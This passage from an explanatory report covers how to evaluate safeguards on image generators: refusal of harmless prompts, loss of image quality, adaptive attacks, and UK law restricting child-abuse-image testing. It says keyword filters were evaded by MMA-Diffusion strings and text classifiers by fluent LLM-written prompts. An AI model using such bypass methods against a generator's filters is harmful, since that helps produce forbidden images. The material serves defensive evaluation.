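Any evaluation of a defence also needs to report how often it refuses harmless requests, because a service that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on a safeguard inside the generator, points out that most image-safety benchmarks release only risky prompts, so they cannot measure this rate. The most informative harmless prompts are those close to what the service blocks, such as a request for a wolf on the dog-free service.

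Image quality matters too, because a safety rate alone doesn't show how a defense affects ordinary images. In *T2ISafety*, MACE was the most effective of four methods for suppressing harmful concepts, raising the share of safe images from 52.7% to 79.9%. Zhang and colleagues also found it effective, but it lowered their score for how well images match ordinary prompts from 30.97 to 25.08. TRCE, another erasure method, lowered the score only to 30.48.

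Finally, the attacker should know about the defence and have a chance to adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues built a keyword filter that reduced the share of plain prompts producing unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 79.0% to 11.9%, compared with 17.0% for a text classifier. But they had taken the keywords from the benchmark's own prompts, and MMA-Diffusion's strings, which avoid such words, often got past the filter.

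The text classifier caught those strings much more reliably but was vulnerable to fluent prompts written by language models. A developer who tested either filter against only one kind of attack could easily have declared it secure. Even running all five of the study's attacks is a weaker test than having someone design a new attack for that defence.

### Tests that the law restricts

Researchers usually confirm a jailbreak by producing the forbidden image. They cannot do this for child sexual abuse material, because creating it can be a crime even in a safety test. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) reported that criminal liability prevented developers in Britain from running such tests. According to a UK Government policy paper, developers therefore cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify that a fix works.

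Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator designed for such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It includes defences for investigating or preventing crime and for work by the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page.

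Under a separate testing defence, the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing what a model can do, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. CARE wrote that the authorised testers would include technology companies and child protection charities. Hanson (2025) extended the plan to extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

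Under the Act, researchers may test only if the government authorises them through regulations. Only certain provisions of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the image-generator offence was still not in force in August. British authorisation does not protect testers from other countries' laws.

A developer without authorisation can still check whether the prompt filter refuses forbidden requests before the generator makes an image, and whether the generator produces sexual images of adults. These tests can reveal weak safeguards but cannot establish how often a generator would produce the illegal material. Anyone who publicly claims to have measured that rate should therefore explain who authorised the test.

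### A checklist for claims that a generator is broken or secure

- Does "success" mean that the request passed, that the image broke the rules, or that it also matched the request?
- How many images and queries did each request get, and did refused queries count?
- Did people check the prompts, and did the researchers select them because they worked on a particular generator?
- Who or what judged the images, and how often does that judge miss violations or flag harmless pictures of this kind?
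- Which product or checkpoint did the researchers test, on what date, and with which safeguards switched on?
- For a claimed defence, how many harmless requests does it refuse, and how much does it reduce image quality?
- Did the attacker know how the defence works and have time to design an attack against it?
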